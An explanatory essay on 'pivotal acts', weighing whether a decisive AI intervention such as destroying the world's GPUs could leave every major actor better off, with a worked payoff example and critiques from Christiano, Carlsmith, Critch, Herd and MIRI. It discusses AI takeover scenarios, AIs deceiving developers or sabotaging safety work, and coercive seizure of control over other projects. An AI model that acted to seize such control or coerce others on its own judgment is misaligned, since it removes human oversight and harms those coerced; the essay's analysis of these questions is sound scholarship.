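# Positive-sum and coercive pivotal acts: could a decisive AI intervention leave every major actor better off?

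## What is a pivotal act, and when is one positive-sum?

A pivotal act is a single action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by ending the period in which anyone could build an AI that wipes humanity out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea, and people who worry about advanced AI have argued over it ever since, mostly about the use of force. In the best-known example, a laboratory uses its own AI to burn the specialised chips (GPUs) that everyone else would need to build another. Other proposed acts involve no attack. For example, an AI might design defences that every country could use, or speed up the research that would make later AIs safe. People disagree about whether an act like this could end the danger, but if it could, every major company and state might be better off.

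The danger begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence would be AI far beyond that level. Researchers who answered a large 2023 survey put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many now expect AGI within a decade. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, because AI systems can help with the research that produces their successors.

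An aligned AI reliably does what its developers or users intend, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will be aligned. Developers train such a system largely by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and Rendall and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a capable system may find an unintended way to get it. Many different goals would also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system that behaved well in the laboratory might behave quite differently outside it. Testing is of limited help because the leading models can often distinguish tests from real use. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could ruin humanity without any malice, simply by using up resources that people need.

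Suppose one laboratory makes its own AI safe but does nothing about anybody else's. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, argued that if each AI project carries some risk of human extinction, the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. With an independent risk *r* per project, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. An illustrative 5% risk per project leaves a 60% chance of surviving ten projects and about an 8% chance of surviving fifty. Dewey also suggested that many projects might be unable or unwilling to make the investments that safety requires. If so, publishing a solution would not be enough. He thought four kinds of strategy could plausibly end the period of risk: international coordination, an AI that acts as a sovereign in its own right, a project that draws on the powers of its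 AI, and some other decisive technological advantage. Of these, only international coordination appears not to require one actor to pull far ahead of everyone else.

A milder version of this reasoning appears in company policy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies a collective-action problem as the main justification. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. An AI company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the policy does not come close to recommending a pivotal act, but it shares the premise that restraint by careful developers leaves careless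 ones free to continue.

### The guarded definition

Yudkowsky set out the concept on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An event that makes a large negative difference on the same timescale is an existential catastrophe. An act qualifies as pivotal if it secures a win outright or drastically raises the probability of one, which Arbital describes as upsetting the gameboard.

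The definition is "guarded", meaning that it comes with a warning against stretching it, which Yudkowsky expected people to be tempted to do. A researcher who learns that a project matters less than she thought can nearly always find some chain of consequences by which it still matters a little. One of Arbital's examples is an AI so tightly confined that it can only report whether certain theorems, chosen beforehand, have proofs. This AI isn't pivotal under the guarded definition, even though it could advance mathematics and mathematics is useful for alignment, because mathematics has many other inputs and the basic situation stays the same. In another example, a funder offers grants for AI safety because of the risk of extinction, and an applicant proposes a paper on unemployed truckers. The applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostility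 makes an arms race harder to prevent. Even if every link holds, the applicant is using the importance of extinction to justify funding a paper about trucking.

A deck of cards can illustrate the threshold for a pivotal act. A few aces represent superintelligences, and the many other cards represent lesser inventions. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace a disastrous one. The dealer deals until an ace appears or another card stops the deal. Removing one lesser card or dealing 1% more slowly changes nothing important. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable, but it would still not be pivotal under Arbital's definition. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the game continues afterwards.

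Arbital's example of such a card is a limited AI that builds a device for scanning human brains and running them as software. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives the group half a million researcher-years per calendar year. The uploads would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail, but they could do centuries of unhurried work within months. This case differs from the theorem-checker, which makes one contribution among many, because there would be no uploads without the AI.

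Uploading fifty willing researchers takes nothing from anyone, but what the uploads do next may involve force. One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, liked the upload proposal because thousands of fast-thinking copies could watch AGI projects around the world and "locally intervene before anything dangerous happens". The commenter preferred this to destroying property on a mass scale. It is surely gentler, but it would still subject people to surveillance and intervention they had not agreed to. Whether a pivotal act attacks nobody can therefore depend on whether the act includes the later steps of the plan.

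The meaning of "pivotal" has narrowed since Yudkowsky introduced the term. It originally covered disasters as well as rescues, so an AI that destroyed the world counted as a pivotal event. Researchers kept needing a short term for the rescues alone, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for good events. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates the original Arbital entry to 2015 and the term's rapid spread to 2021, when MIRI published a series of conversations. By that account, most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition. This may explain some of the confusion over whether a pivotal act has to be violent, since the example they were most likely to see was the one about burning chips.

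Arbital's list of candidates is broader. It includes making some humans significantly smarter than anyone alive today, as well as preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with only "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". Curing cancer would do a lot of good, but it is not on the list because the alignment problem would remain. Arbital classes a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as borderline.

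The drawback of this guard is that somebody who searches only for single decisive moves will tend to overlook smaller ones that add up. A card that moves the odds by one percentage point is not pivotal, but forty such cards could do as much as one that is. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch uses the term "pivotal process" for a related possibility, in which many institutions reach the decisive outcome through separate steps.

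### Three things "positive-sum" can mean

The definition of a pivotal act doesn't specify who gains from it. People who call some of these acts "positive-sum" may mean any of three properties, and an act can have one without having all three.

In the ordinary sense, an act is positive-sum when total gains exceed total losses, even if some people lose badly. A new port that enriches a region by a billion dollars and costs its fishermen ten million is positive-sum, even if nobody compensates the fishermen. Pivotal acts meet this definition almost automatically. If an act makes a large positive difference a billion years later, hardly any loss today could outweigh its total benefit to everyone who will ever live. Being positive-sum is therefore little reason to prefer one pivotal act to another, since a brutal act would qualify as readily as a kind one if both worked.

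A Pareto improvement is more demanding, because at least one actor must end up better off and none worse off. The port becomes a Pareto improvement if its owners pay the fishermen enough to cover their losses. Until they pay, it is only a potential one. This is the sense that matters for whether an intervention could leave every major actor better off.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, used the phrase differently in 2022, for acts that create new value or capabilities rather than transfer control over what already exists. This distinction concerns how an act works and is a poor guide to who benefits. A firm that invents a better battery creates value but may bankrupt its competitor. Taking the car keys from a drunk friend only transfers control, yet the friend is probably better off.

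### Benefit without consent

The friend with the car keys also shows that an act can benefit someone without their consent. He may be grateful in the morning, but he did not agree to it the night before. A coercive act uses force or threats against actors who have not consented, and it remains coercive even if they end up better off. A destructive act is a coercive act that disables or destroys what others own. Coercion need not involve destruction. For example, a country that broke into a rival's computer networks to repair their security flaws would be coercing the rival, but would also benefit it if the repairs held.

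Consent matters even when the benefit is real, partly because an act imposed without it may require continued force. *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do*, an essay by a member of the Existential Risk Observatory (ASI is superintelligence, and "foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement), makes this objection to the plan to destroy or disable chips. People who lose their chips can make new ones. Unless someone has persuaded them of the danger, they will want to, and they will resent whoever stops them. The AI or its operators would therefore have to suppress humanity for as long as the danger lasts. On this view, the plan is mainly one of suppression, and destroying the chips is incidental.

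The essay's alternative is an AI that demonstrates its powers without harming anyone, explains the danger and the available remedy, and then switches itself off, leaving people to decide whether to regulate. This respects consent about as well as any intervention by a superintelligence could. But it may not be pivotal, because the danger would remain if people heard the warning and voted to carry on. The essay also overstates its case against force when it refers to suppressing humanity forever. A ban would only have to last until somebody solved alignment or the people under it came to accept the reasons for it. That could still take a long time, and any assessment of whether the ban leaves its targets better off should include the burdens of living under it.

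### Three actors and a 40% risk

Whether a pivotal act leaves every actor better off depends heavily on what it is compared with, as an example with invented numbers shows. A leader in AI, a rival and a third country have futures worth 60, 50 and 30 respectively if no catastrophe comes, and 0 each if one does. The leader can do nothing, destroy its rivals' AI hardware, or share a defensive technology with everyone. Destroying the hardware removes all the risk and leaves futures worth 70, 35 and 25. Sharing the technology leaves futures worth 65, 55 and 40, assuming for now that it removes the risk just as completely. Whether any real defence could do that is a hard question.

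| | Leader | Rival | Third country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, and no catastrophe comes | 60 | 50 | 30 | 140 |
| Do nothing, with a 20% risk | 48 | 40 | 24 | 112 |
| Do nothing, with a 40% risk | 36 | 30 | 18 | 84 |
| Destroy rivals' hardware | 70 | 35 | 25 | 130 |
| Share the defence | 65 | 55 | 40 | 160 |

If the risk is 40%, doing nothing gives the rival a 60% chance of a future worth 50, or 30 on average. Losing its hardware leaves it with 35. The third country goes from 18 to 25, and the leader from 36 to 70. All three gain, so the destructive act is a Pareto improvement, even though it is an attack on a country that never agreed to it.

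If the risk is only 20%, doing nothing is worth 40 to the rival, and the same attack still leaves it with 35, so the rival loses 5. The rival breaks even at a risk of 30%, where 50 × (1 − *p*) = 35.

The third country gains from the attack if the risk is above about 17%. The total rises if the risk is above about 7%, since 140 × (1 − *p*) is then less than 130. So at a risk of 10%, the attack is positive-sum in the ordinary sense, but both weaker actors lose. The leader gains at any risk, even zero, because it prefers 70 to 60. It would want to attack whether it believed the risk was 40% or zero, so the weaker actors can't infer the risk from its willingness to attack.

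The attack should also be compared with shared defence, not just with inaction. At a 40% risk, the attack leaves the rival 5 better off than inaction would, but the rival can object that shared defence would have left it 20 better off than the attack did. The third country can object that it would have been 15 better off. Only the leader does better from the attack than from sharing, by 5, so it will attack if it considers only its own payoff. In principle, the other two could each pay the leader 3 in return for sharing. The leader would then end with 71, the rival with 52 and the third country with 37, all more than under the attack. But this supposes that they can make such payments and trust one another to keep the bargain.

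### A favour or a theft

In the example I stipulated the risk, but real actors have to estimate it, and their estimates will differ. Suppose the leader believes the risk is 40% and the rival believes it is 20%. Each can calculate correctly from its own estimate, yet the leader will conclude that destroying the rival's hardware makes the rival better off by 5, while the rival will conclude that it makes the rival worse off by 5.

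Disagreement on this scale would not be unusual. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some published estimates. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, gave a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome in 2023. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at everything. These people were answering somewhat different questions, and the payoffs in the example are invented, so the comparison shouldn't be given much weight. But if the rival in the example took its figure from anywhere in Amodei's range, it would regard the attack as a loss,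 even though Amodei takes the danger seriously. The third country's verdict would depend on where in the range its figure fell.

Better measurement might narrow the gap, but it will probably be hard to achieve. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They therefore expect different parties to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, so a government might refuse to believe in a risk that its own scientists took seriously.

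Actors can also agree on the probability of a catastrophe and disagree about how bad it would be. I set its value at 0, which treats extinction as only the absence of a good future. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, models two states that must each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and it allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning safely. If the rival thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as its untroubled future would be good, it values a catastrophe at −50, and its break-even risk falls from 30% to 15%. The preprint also assigns a 15% risk of catastrophe to a state that races. A rival that accepted this figure would be indifferent to the attack if it valued a catastrophe at −50, and would lose 7.5 from the attack if it valued a catastrophe at 0.

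In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing is in each state's own interest if the cost is high enough, without anyone having to attack. The model treats that cost as a single objective quantity that both states face. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on their perception of the cost, but they leave to future work the case that matters most for judging a forceful pivotal act, in which two states hold different beliefs about it.

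An actor's baseline is higher if it expects to win the race, and actors tend to be optimistic about their chances. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that restraint by everyone is a Pareto improvement on a race by everyone, partly because no actor can be sure of winning, but it concedes that winner-take-all gains threaten this claim. If the rival in the example believed it had an even chance of overtaking the leader and getting the 60 itself, it would value a future without catastrophe at 55, and the attack would benefit it only if the risk of catastrophe were above 36%.

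The numbers also leave out relative gains. States often care how they fare compared with a rival, and the attack widens the gap between leader and rival to 35 points, while doing nothing at a 40% risk of catastrophe leaves an expected gap of 6. If the rival minded each point of the gap even a fifth as much as it valued a point of its own welfare, it would prefer risking the catastrophe to the attack. Shared defence leaves a gap of 10, and the rival would reject it only if it cared far more about its standing than about its own welfare.

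Shared defence is robust to nearly all of these disagreements because, in the example, it beats doing nothing even when no catastrophe comes (65 against 60, 55 against 50, and 40 against 30). If a catastrophe would have come, the advantage is larger. The rival can therefore accept without first settling what the risk is or believing anything the leader says about it.

Game theorists have studied improvements of this kind in a more general setting. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) includes a case in which two players can replace their game with a substitute. If an outcome of the original game has payoffs *v*₁ and *v*₂, the corresponding outcome of the substitute has payoffs 0.5*v*₁ + 2.5 and 0.5*v*₂ + 2.5, so payoffs of 1 and 3 become 3 and 4. Each outcome of the substitute is better for both players than the corresponding outcome of the original.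 The two games also have the same structure once one option has dropped out, which is the reason for assuming that people would play them the same way. If they would, both players should prefer the substitute whatever they expected to happen in the original. Shared defence depends on a different assumption, that the defence works. A rival that doubted this would again have to estimate probabilities, though it would still have its hardware.

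That argument doesn't apply to the destructive act. The act benefits the rival only if a catastrophe was otherwise likely enough, and if it succeeds, nobody will ever observe whether that was true. A rival that put the risk at 20% beforehand will have lost its hardware and seen no catastrophe, but it already thought there probably wouldn't be one.

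## Why do some argue that only a forceful act would be enough?

Shared defence did well in the three-actor example because, by assumption, it removed the whole risk. Suppose instead that everyone gets the defence but the 40% risk remains. The leader's future is then worth 39, the rival's 33 and the third country's 24. All three would do better under the attack, which leaves them with 70, 35 and 25. A gentle act that fails to end the danger can therefore be worse for everyone than a forceful one that succeeds. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that the gentle acts people propose would fail, because an AI weak enough to be safe is also too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

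### No weak pivotal acts

A weak pivotal act is one that people could perform with an AI too limited to be dangerous. Yudkowsky's argument that none exists starts from the spread of the technology. Suitable chips are widely available, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so others will soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first. He guessed that two years after the leading actor could destroy the world, five others could too. In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, he had given a similar estimate, saying that at best there would be between three months and two years in which only a very few actors had AGI. If those actors all held back, they would gain time, but the danger would remain unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

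A single failure would be enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI would need little more than an internet connection. It could order custom proteins from commercial laboratories, persuade somebody to mix them, and use the result to build microscopic machines that killed everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do. Engineers usually get difficult things right by failing and trying again, but they couldn't do that here because nobody would survive the first failure.

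Somebody therefore has to stop every project that would fail, and Yudkowsky argues that this takes more power than people now have. Otherwise they could do it today without waiting for AI. The careless builders would resist, and they are about as capable as the people trying to stop them.

The last premise is that an AI capable of such an act can't also be too weak to be dangerous. It would have to find strategies that people couldn't find for themselves, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can create that ability without also creating the ability to do harm. He compares it to a system that learns to drive red cars and can therefore drive blue ones too. Its builders can at best train it to refuse. Even a well-built AI of this strength would resemble a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only as long as its design keeps it under control. A much weaker system would be safe without such precautions,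 but it wouldn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

These premises imply that a pivotal act needs a powerful AI, but not that it needs force. Some argue that force is also necessary because the careless builders would resist. A gentler act would have to change each careless builder's mind or make that builder's AIs harmless.

The argument also affects how much risk an act may carry. Yudkowsky considers extinction close to certain on the present course, and he wrote that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. In the three-actor example, a 95% risk of catastrophe would reduce the expected value of the rival's future to 2.5, while an attack with an even chance of killing everyone would still be worth 17.5 to the rival. But if the risk of catastrophe were 40%, doing nothing would be worth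 30, far more than the same attack. The case for such a dangerous act therefore depends on how likely extinction is without it, and people who reject Yudkowsky's estimate need not accept the risks he would.

### Burning all GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficiently powerful act is burning all the GPUs in the world. In the debate with Ngo, he imagined self-replicating microscopic machines that would spread through the open air and melt the chips. He wasn't proposing this. The machines would have to cope with the complicated outside world, so getting an AI to design them safely would take far more alignment work than some other acts. He chose the example as a slight overestimate of the power required. He also believes every sufficient act lies outside what mainstream politics will consider, so he uses an example he doesn't advocate in order to discuss the subject without defending a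 real plan.

The example is useful for testing whether an alignment proposal would work on a system able to shut down every GPU. Yudkowsky says many clever proposals fail this test immediately, because either the system they describe couldn't do anything that powerful or the method wouldn't align a system that could.

But the example can't show that a workable act exists. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, one that was easier to align but also politically unacceptable, and he didn't say what it was. Critics reply that nobody can judge whether a narrow AI could perform an act without knowing the details, which are probably horribly complicated. I think this complaint is fair. It doesn't affect the argument against weak acts, but the case for a strong one is hard to assess without those details.

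### Acts that destroy nothing

Uploading human researchers, one of Arbital's candidate pivotal acts, would attack nobody and seems fast enough. Even in three months, the short end of Yudkowsky's window, Arbital's fifty uploads would do 125,000 researcher-years of work. One defender of pivotal acts usually has in mind a similar plan, in which an aligned AGI helps produce fast human emulations that then design a fully aligned successor, without anyone physically interfering with other projects. If the project's lead were too small, though, the emulations or their successor might have to interfere.

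Critics doubt that uploading would arrive in time. Anyone who can run human minds as software has software at least as capable as a human, and the critics expect more dangerous kinds of AI to reach that level first. An AI good enough at neuroscience to make uploading possible would also have to be fairly general, which makes it harder to call the act weak. A partial answer is to use a limited AI only to build the scanning equipment, then test the equipment on increasingly complex animals before scanning people. That would reduce how much anyone had to trust the AI, but the tests might take too long.

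Ngo suggested skipping the uploads and having AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. He thought a system trained mainly to understand the world might become much better than people at science without acquiring goals about the world. Yudkowsky replied that alignment research was an especially dangerous task to give an AI, since it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He would rather ask a superintelligence to engineer microscopic machines.

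Yudkowsky didn't rule out every narrow system. Suppose aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem. He thought an AI might find the proof by combining an enormous number of shallow patterns, without reasoning deeply enough to be dangerous. That would be a weak pivotal act, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would end the danger.

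Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, gives an example with no central controlling authority. In this example, every machine-learning researcher understands the danger, so they restrain themselves.

Persuading every researcher would need no force, but it is hard to turn into a plan. Persuading 99.9% of a hundred thousand researchers would leave a hundred unpersuaded. Some who understood the danger might carry on anyway because stopping alone leaves the field to less careful developers, which is the reason Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause. An AI that could reliably change every researcher's mind would also probably need the detailed model of human psychology that Yudkowsky considers so dangerous. He dismissed weaker persuasion too, writing in 2022 that an AI that improved public debate would be nice to have but wouldn't stop the next laboratory.

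Mayer concedes that every pivotal act he knows of must eventually produce some powerful controlling structure, because keeping the world free of misaligned AGI requires a lot of control over it. He says this is equally true of regulation, and complains that people who prefer regulation often overlook this. He is right that a regulator able to stop every project would be very powerful. But a laboratory that burned the world's GPUs would have seized that power, whereas governments can grant it to a regulator.

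### If alignment works, obedient AGIs spread

Solving alignment might not remove the need for a pivotal act. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first aligned AGIs to follow orders, partly because obedience seems easier to build than good values and partly because the people who run AI projects like power. If nobody intervenes, these systems will spread, each able to improve itself. Eventually some owner may tell an AGI to hide while it builds up its intelligence and factories, then take over. Herd calls this a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players and only one round, where whoever attacks first probably wins.

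The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, a world with nine owners would have about a 40% chance of getting through ten years without one. With fifty owners, the chance would be below 1%. Herd notes that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with only nine states holding them. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligence might also survive for a while. My calculation leaves out deterrence, which has probably helped in the nuclear case, but deterrence depends on the victim being able to strike back, and in Herd's scenario the victim may not be able to.

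Herd originally doubted that the leading project would prevent this by performing a pivotal act. He argued that if AI improves gradually, the first AGI won't be able to design chip-melting machines. Its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. A commenter replied that Herd was contradicting himself, because a first attack that wins can also prevent anyone from building another AGI. That makes it a pivotal act, so a pivotal act can't be so difficult. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but said that even a successful act might be bloody, so ethical owners would hesitate and the worst owner might attack first.

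After the discussion, Herd changed his forecast and expected the first groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before the technology spread. He hoped they would declare a global moratorium, enforce it with minimal force and share the benefits broadly. His argument doesn't depend on alignment being hard, but it assumes that attack would beat defence even against many comparable AGIs. That assumption is much less certain than the spread of the technology.

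### Many improvements in place of one act

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that AI systems might abruptly and permanently disempower humanity, but he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could reduce the danger without any single contribution having to be decisive. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly what unaligned AI might do, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. Free energy is, roughly, whatever a hostile AI could easily take because nobody else has taken it, such as money and influence. If many well-behaved AIs are already competing for these things, less is left for a hostile one.

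Christiano mainly disputes the premise that AI must be dangerous before it can be useful enough. He expects AI to improve at research gradually, so that by the time any system could design the machines in Yudkowsky's story, weaker systems would already have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. He expects AI systems to be able to speed up alignment research greatly by the time they can double the pace of AI research. He admits that this doesn't guarantee a solution, since AIs might fail at alignment just as people have.

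Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (March 2025) develops a similar strategy, which he suggests calling a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". AIs would help people do alignment research, measure the risk, and restrain development when the risk is too high. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs can radically improve all three but can't disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. If developers can pause only for a limited time, this may be the best time to do it, because the AIs could use the extra months for this work. But he isn't sure that a sweet spot exists, and he thinks developers might rush through it.

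Yudkowsky treats whether an AI is weak enough to be safe as a question about the AI alone. Carlsmith thinks it also depends on how good people's countermeasures are, such as computer security, monitoring for rogue systems and preparation for engineered diseases. AIs can help with these tasks, so a level of capability that would be dangerous today might become usable later. Yudkowsky thinks that confinement works only on relatively weak AGIs, so the dispute is largely about how much those AGIs could accomplish.

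Carlsmith lists several serious objections to his own strategy. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Power-seeking AIs may sabotage safety work while helping with everything else. And AIs capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, as Yudkowsky argued. A commenter on the essay adds a worry like Dewey's, that every developer has to stay within safe limits.

That seems to me the hardest objection for Christiano and Carlsmith to answer, because a careless company can ignore any amount of good research. But Carlsmith's list of uses for AI includes ways to deal with such a company, such as monitoring built into chips and cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects. So some of the thousand cuts might be coercive, though none would require the power to overcome the whole world.

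### The day after

Critics argue that if a team melted every GPU, every government would regard the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild the chip factories and resume the race in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the team would need an AI that could defeat every military, and it would then have to govern the world itself or persuade existing governments to support its agenda. An AI that could do all this safely might not be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. But the appeal of a pivotal act was that a limited AI could perform it before anyone had solved alignment in general.

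One defender replied that melting the GPUs once wouldn't be pivotal, since the act must also prevent people from making more. The defender suggested that an AGI might release machines that were very hard to eradicate and only destroyed GPUs, or might use propaganda, which need not provoke governments. These were only meant to illustrate the range of possibilities. The critic answered that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU, and that propaganda powerful enough to work would amount to an AI-run world government.

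Christiano similarly objects that the power to restrict the world's computers would also let a laboratory dictate a new world order, so existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how difficult a secret takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond to the possibility. Christiano would rather try to persuade governments to restrict AI by ordinary means. He admits that success would be unusual by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

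Defenders of unilateral action answer by pointing to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In 2022 they pointed out that the world had not banned it, even though plagues are easier to understand than misaligned AI and far less money was at stake. This is good evidence that an effective ban on AI would be hard to achieve, but it doesn't show that the forceful plan is more likely to work than a ban, because it gives no evidence that a laboratory could defeat every army.

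### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

A team might try to avoid some of the danger by letting its AI write a plan but not act on it. People would check the plan and carry it out only if it seemed safe. Yudkowsky argues that this can't work for a pivotal act. If people couldn't have devised the plan, the AI must have used knowledge that they lack, so they can't work out all the consequences. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century who could study the whole design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the relevant physics. The AI might also have written the plan to deceive them.

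Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field it is much easier to verify work than to produce it. The air conditioner example partly supports Christiano's point. People in the thirteenth century couldn't have predicted what an air conditioner would do, but they could have felt the cold air if someone had built one for them.

Only some plans allow a trial of this kind. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it. Researchers can try a new alignment method on weak models, although success there doesn't guarantee success on stronger ones. Nobody can rehearse the destruction of every GPU, and a fatal mistake might not show until after the machines had spread. I therefore find Christiano persuasive about research, which is mostly what he wants AIs to do, and Yudkowsky persuasive about a single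 irreversible act.

### What Yudkowsky and MIRI now propose

Yudkowsky has moved away from hoping that AGI will be the means of rescue. According to a description from early 2024 that Carlsmith quotes, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, both believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They thought people should first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result. Since this plan no longer relies on an aligned AGI to help create the uploads, as the older proposal did, they thought humanity would probably need a long pause in AI development to make time for enhancement.

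In 2025 and 2026, Yudkowsky and MIRI have mainly argued for a halt. The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted by The Decoder, is that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. The claim makes no exception for a group that intends to use its superintelligence for a pivotal act. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarises the book's recommendation as an immediate ban on all AI capabilities research. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, they defend speaking openly about the danger and call for far more officials, in the United States and elsewhere, to get involved. MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing*, celebrates astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's public support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

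This position retains most of the 2022 argument. Yudkowsky still thinks that one superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it, so somebody still has to stop every project. But in 2021 he told Ngo that there was apparently nothing people could do to achieve this without superintelligence, whereas an effective treaty would achieve it. The treaty would have to halt AI progress worldwide, because he warned in 2022 that without such a halt, restraint by the leading actors would only delay the disaster.

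## What does planning a forceful act do to trust?

A treaty to halt AI worldwide would need governments and companies to trust one another a little, or at least to accept inspections instead. Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a laboratory damages this trust just by planning a forceful pivotal act. The laboratory would have to hold the plan for years before any AI could carry it out, and Critch thinks the plan would do harm all that time, even if the act never took place.

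Critch was answering an argument he had heard from dozens of people in effective altruism and rationalist circles, two overlapping communities that discussed AI risk early. The argument was that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Some were joking, but at least a dozen were serious and, when Critch pressed them, said that laboratories were morally obliged to do it.

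Critch counts an act as forceful if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A laboratory might hack into competitors' systems and destroy their data, send out tiny robots that wreck hardware without hurting anyone, or demonstrate a powerful weapon and then bargain. He also includes machine-written media campaigns to get competitors shut down by law. That stretches the word "forceful", since companies already lobby against each other, but a company that learned a competitor was preparing such a campaign would still regard that competitor as an enemy.

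### Harm before the act

A laboratory that plans to shut down everyone else needs to hire people who share, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to find it hard to collaborate with other institutions in good faith, so those institutions will stop wanting to work with the laboratory or support it.

The same attitude would divide the laboratory. "Us against the world" can hold a small team together, but as the team grows, its members know each other less well, some leave for other institutions, and newcomers arrive with more conventional opinions. If a newcomer favoured working with regulators, for instance, colleagues could take a policy disagreement as a sign that he would betray the plan. Critch predicts that the team would get along badly and be hard to manage.

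If the team did build a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it. They would have spent years waiting to make a difference, and any delay would give competitors time to shut them down or prepare a defence. The safest choice might be to test the AI for several more months. Critch fears that the team would do something rash instead, and so increase the risk of extinction. The AI might be deceiving its developers, and they would be relying on it to invade other people's property all over the world.

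Competitors would also respond to the plan. If the winner intends to shut down the losers, every laboratory that loses the race loses its say over the future and its chance to try its own approach to alignment, so Critch expects laboratories to take more risks to win. Competitors would probably find out about the plan, because staff change jobs and take what they know with them. They might then fear for their own staff's safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Critch thinks this fear would make people more desperate and less careful.

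A laboratory that kept its plan secret in the hope of avoiding the racing and the fear would still face quarrels inside the team and pressure to act. Secrecy would probably make the quarrels worse, because the leadership would have to treat every employee who might resign as a possible leak.

Some readers thought Critch's own wording was harmful. One complained that the word "intentions" suggests bad intentions, and that by publicising these ones so negatively Critch would spread the fear he was warning about. Critch had a similar worry that jokes about melting chip factories may badly frighten people who don't realise they are exaggerations. A commenter on his later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, objected to any norm that treats such strategies as villainous and unmentionable, because people already hide their real opinions about AGI. Such a norm could also reduce trust,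 because if nobody may discuss forceful acts, outsiders can't tell a laboratory that has rejected them from one that is quietly preparing one.

### Who should hold the switch

Critch denies that the first group to build a safe AGI should attack the other projects, though he accepts most of the case for force. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets the other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he argues that well before AGI, a company will develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who hadn't believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company needn't do everything itself at the last minute. He later developed this idea into his proposal for a change made by many institutions.

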